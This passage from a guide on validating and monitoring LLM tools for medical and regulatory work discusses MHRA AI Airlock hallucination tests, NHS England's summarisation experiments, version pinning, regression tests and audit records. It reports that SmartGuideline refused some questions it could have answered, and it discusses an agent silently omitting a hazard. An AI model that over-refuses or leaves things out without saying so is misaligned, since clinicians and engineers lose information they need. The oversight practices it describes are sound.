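The AI Airlock produced a real example of a result with no errors. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from British clinical guidelines and cites its sources. It is supposed to decline to answer if it finds no relevant information. In the tests, doctors questioned either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o without knowing which, and people then checked every answer for hallucinations, meaning plausible but false content.

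The first-round figures below come from the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on a workshop held on 28 February 2025. They include only major hallucinations, meaning those that could affect a clinical decision. The second-round figures come from the later programme report.

| Round | Tool | Answers tested | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 | 35 (10.5%) |
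| First | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Second | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Second | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

This is good evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinates less than GPT-4o did on such questions, but not that it never hallucinates. By the formula above, 436 answers without a hallucination put the upper bound on its hallucination rate at about 0.7%, or one answer in 146. AutoMedica planned the study to detect a difference between rates of roughly 5% and zero, which needed only 203 answers from each tool, and a study of that size cannot rule out a rare and dangerous error.

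In the first round, SmartGuideline avoided false answers partly by refusing to answer questions it could have answered. In the second round, small changes in wording still affected whether it answered. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A test set should therefore include the same request in several wordings.

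The workshop participants warned that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially if the clinician does not know it is missing. The MHRA programme report rated the omissions as low risk because a missing answer gives a clinician nothing to act on. That reasoning holds for a visible refusal, such as the pump agent writing "no test of release 1.1 found", because an engineer can then order the test. If the agent instead leaves the surge out of the hazard analysis without saying so, nobody knows to look for it.

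The two MHRA reports also give different figures for the size of the first round. The programme report gives 413 answers from SmartGuideline, while the other gives 333. Since 333 and 80 add up to 413, somebody may have mistaken the total for SmartGuideline's share. The conclusion is the same either way, but a maker should keep the individual results to resolve such discrepancies.

### What makes a measurement out of date

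The workshop participants recommended controlling model versions, monitoring the tool in use and setting limits on its error rate before approval. The MHRA published their views as a record of the discussion, not as official policy.

Regulatory professionals made a similar case at a RAPS conference in Barcelona on 5 and 6 November 2026. According to RAPS's *AI in regulatory*, a panel advised people who use AI tools in regulatory work to take a risk-based approach throughout the tool's life and to go beyond validation to catch potential problems. This is sound advice because an initial validation covers one model, one prompt and one collection of documents, any of which can change the following week.

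NHS England tested how such changes affect Safe Summarisation, using synthetic patient notes and scores that came mostly from an LLM judge. The results appear in the MHRA case studies.

**A new model version** can improve one quality and damage another. When NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries became more complete and more concise but less readable. The newer model tended to pack in more information. For the pump, a new model may also make different errors from the old one, so catch rates measured on the old model's output may no longer apply, even with the same reviewers.

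Even a short change to a prompt can have a measurable effect. A few opening sentences telling the model it was a senior consultant made the summaries more complete. Telling it that it was an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable. NHS England also warns that a different prompt can change how confidently a summary states something, for example by turning "likely" into "confirmed".

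**New kinds of document** may cause errors that the monitoring misses. NHS England added an invented disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period, and its scores did not reveal the change. It suggests that the model may have inferred what the disease was from the context, in which case the summaries were still good. Another possibility is that neither the summarising model nor the judge could recognise the disease, so the judge could not detect a problem. This would be dangerous, and the scores alone are not enough to establish which explanation is correct. The completeness score fell only after NHS England had removed the symptoms and other details from the notes.

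The pump maker might meet this problem with a new tubing supplier that states compliance per kilopascal instead of per mmHg. An agent that overlooks the unit would get the alarm delay wrong by a factor of about 7.5. If the test set contains no such specification, the agent's score will not change.

**An unannounced update** by the model's provider is harder to handle because the maker does not know when to test. According to the MHRA, developers in the AI Airlock's second phase said that changes in a provider's model can be hard to link to a particular event.

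A maker that finds frequent retesting too burdensome may keep using an old model with known faults. Similarly, the MHRA says AI medical devices may become less safe if their makers can't update them efficiently. The maker therefore needs tests quick enough to run for every change, and a fuller set for the changes that matter most.

### Pinning versions and testing changes

Version pinning means requesting one specific version of a model from the provider instead of the newest one. The maker should also pin the prompt, the settings, the search software and the LLM checker, because a change in any of them can affect the result. Providers eventually retire old versions, so a pinned version won't always be available. A model that runs on the maker's own computers is easier to keep fixed, although Suzuki found that even using a different graphics processor changed some verdicts.

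To detect unannounced changes, the maker can run a small set of requests with known answers every morning. If an update breaks 5% of the agent's tasks, 40 varied requests have an 87% chance of including at least one that now fails. If it breaks only 1%, the chance is 33%, so the maker may need several days to notice.

A regression test compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find anything that has got worse. The maker should compare the results case by case, because the total score can improve even when some cases get worse. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 200 cases and the new one fails 8. The new version may have fixed seven old failures and introduced five new ones. If one of those five is a citation of TR-07 for release 1.1, the maker should reject the update despite the better total.

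Because an agent's answers vary, each case needs several runs. An error that occurs in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of not appearing in a single run, a 33% chance of not appearing in five and an 11% chance of not appearing in ten. Scores from an LLM judge vary too. When NHS England ran the same notes through its system 500 times, the completeness score varied widely, while the score for whether the notes supported the statements stayed at its maximum. NHS England took the constant maximum score as a sign that its safeguards worked. Planting errors would be a useful further test, because a judge that missed every unsupported statement would also give the maximum score each time.

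NHS England uses what regulators call a predetermined change control plan, which lists permitted changes in advance and the tests each one must pass. The plan blocks any change that does not meet its limits. The pump maker can use the same method for its drafting agent, although the agent is not a medical device.

Participants at a second workshop, on 11 February 2026, thought that such a plan could usually cover small prompt changes, but that a new version of the underlying model would mostly need a fuller assessment. They also warned that a series of small changes can add up to a significant one, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. NHS England's experiment suggests that even a short prompt change warrants a regression test.

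### Watching what reviewers correct

Between tests, reviewers' corrections are the maker's main source of information about the agent. NHS England tracks edit depth, the number of changes a user makes to a draft before accepting it. A rise may mean that the drafts have become worse, but a fall may mean either that they have improved or that users have become tired or too trusting.

Reviewers may make fewer corrections because the drafts have improved or because they are missing more errors, so the maker needs a second measurement. With the assumed rates from the first example, a reviewer who catches 60% of 15 errors makes nine corrections, while a tired reviewer who catches 30% makes only four or five. The agent would then seem to have improved even though it had not changed. If reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before when corrections fall, the drafts have probably improved.

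The maker should decide in advance which events require new tests. The numbers in this table are examples, and each maker has to choose its own.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the full test set through every check, including the reviewers |
| Failure in the daily requests | Stop accepting drafts until the maker has found the cause |
| Changed prompt or search settings | Run the regression tests, with several runs per case |
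| New type of document | Add test cases of that type, then run the regression tests |
| Reviewers catch under half of the planted errors | Reduce the number of statements per session and measure again |
| Somebody finds a dangerous error in an approved statement | Add it to the test set and recheck similar statements |
| Five small changes, or six months, since the last full test | Run the full test set |

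A system can meet a minimum for average performance and still be unstable. Participants in the AI Airlock discussed a program for reading tissue slides that found about 91% of what it was meant to detect, just above the 90% minimum, but its results varied noticeably from week to week. The pump maker should therefore check each week's results as well as the average.

The maker also needs to be able to restore the last version that passed. For a drafting agent, this may only mean going back to the old model and prompt. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, engineers have to write the documents themselves until the new model passes, so the maker has to keep enough people who can do this.

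### The record an auditor needs

An auditor should be able to pick any approved statement and find out how the maker produced it, who accepted it, and how well the checks worked at the time. A second run might give a different result, so the maker has to save the following when the work is done.

| Auditor's question | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | The request, the prompt version, and the retrieved passages with their document versions |
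| Which system wrote the statement? | The exact model version, the settings and the date |
| What did the agent originally write? | The unedited draft |
| What did the automated checks find? | Each result, with the versions of the rules and the LLM checker |
| What did the reviewer do? | The reviewer's name, the sources opened, the changes made and the reasons |
| How reliable were the checks at the time? | The latest catch rates and false alarm rates, the test set version and the individual results |
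| What has changed since? | A list of changes, with the test results and the person who approved each one |

The maker should write down its limits before it runs a test, and keep records of failed tests as well as successful ones. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the maker adjusted the limit to fit the result or repeated the test until the agent passed. The agent must not be able to edit these records.

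Reviewer data need some care because they show how well named people do their jobs. NHS England found that edit records and free-text comments could identify users, and had not resolved this by the end of its project. The pump maker could restrict access to individual catch rates and give managers only team-wide results.

The record also helps when something goes wrong. Suppose the daily requests show that a provider's update has made the agent confuse release numbers, and the last successful test was two weeks earlier. The maker can list every statement the agent has drafted since that test. If there are 1,200, of which 240 are critical, one person can recheck the critical ones in 12 hours and then start on the rest.
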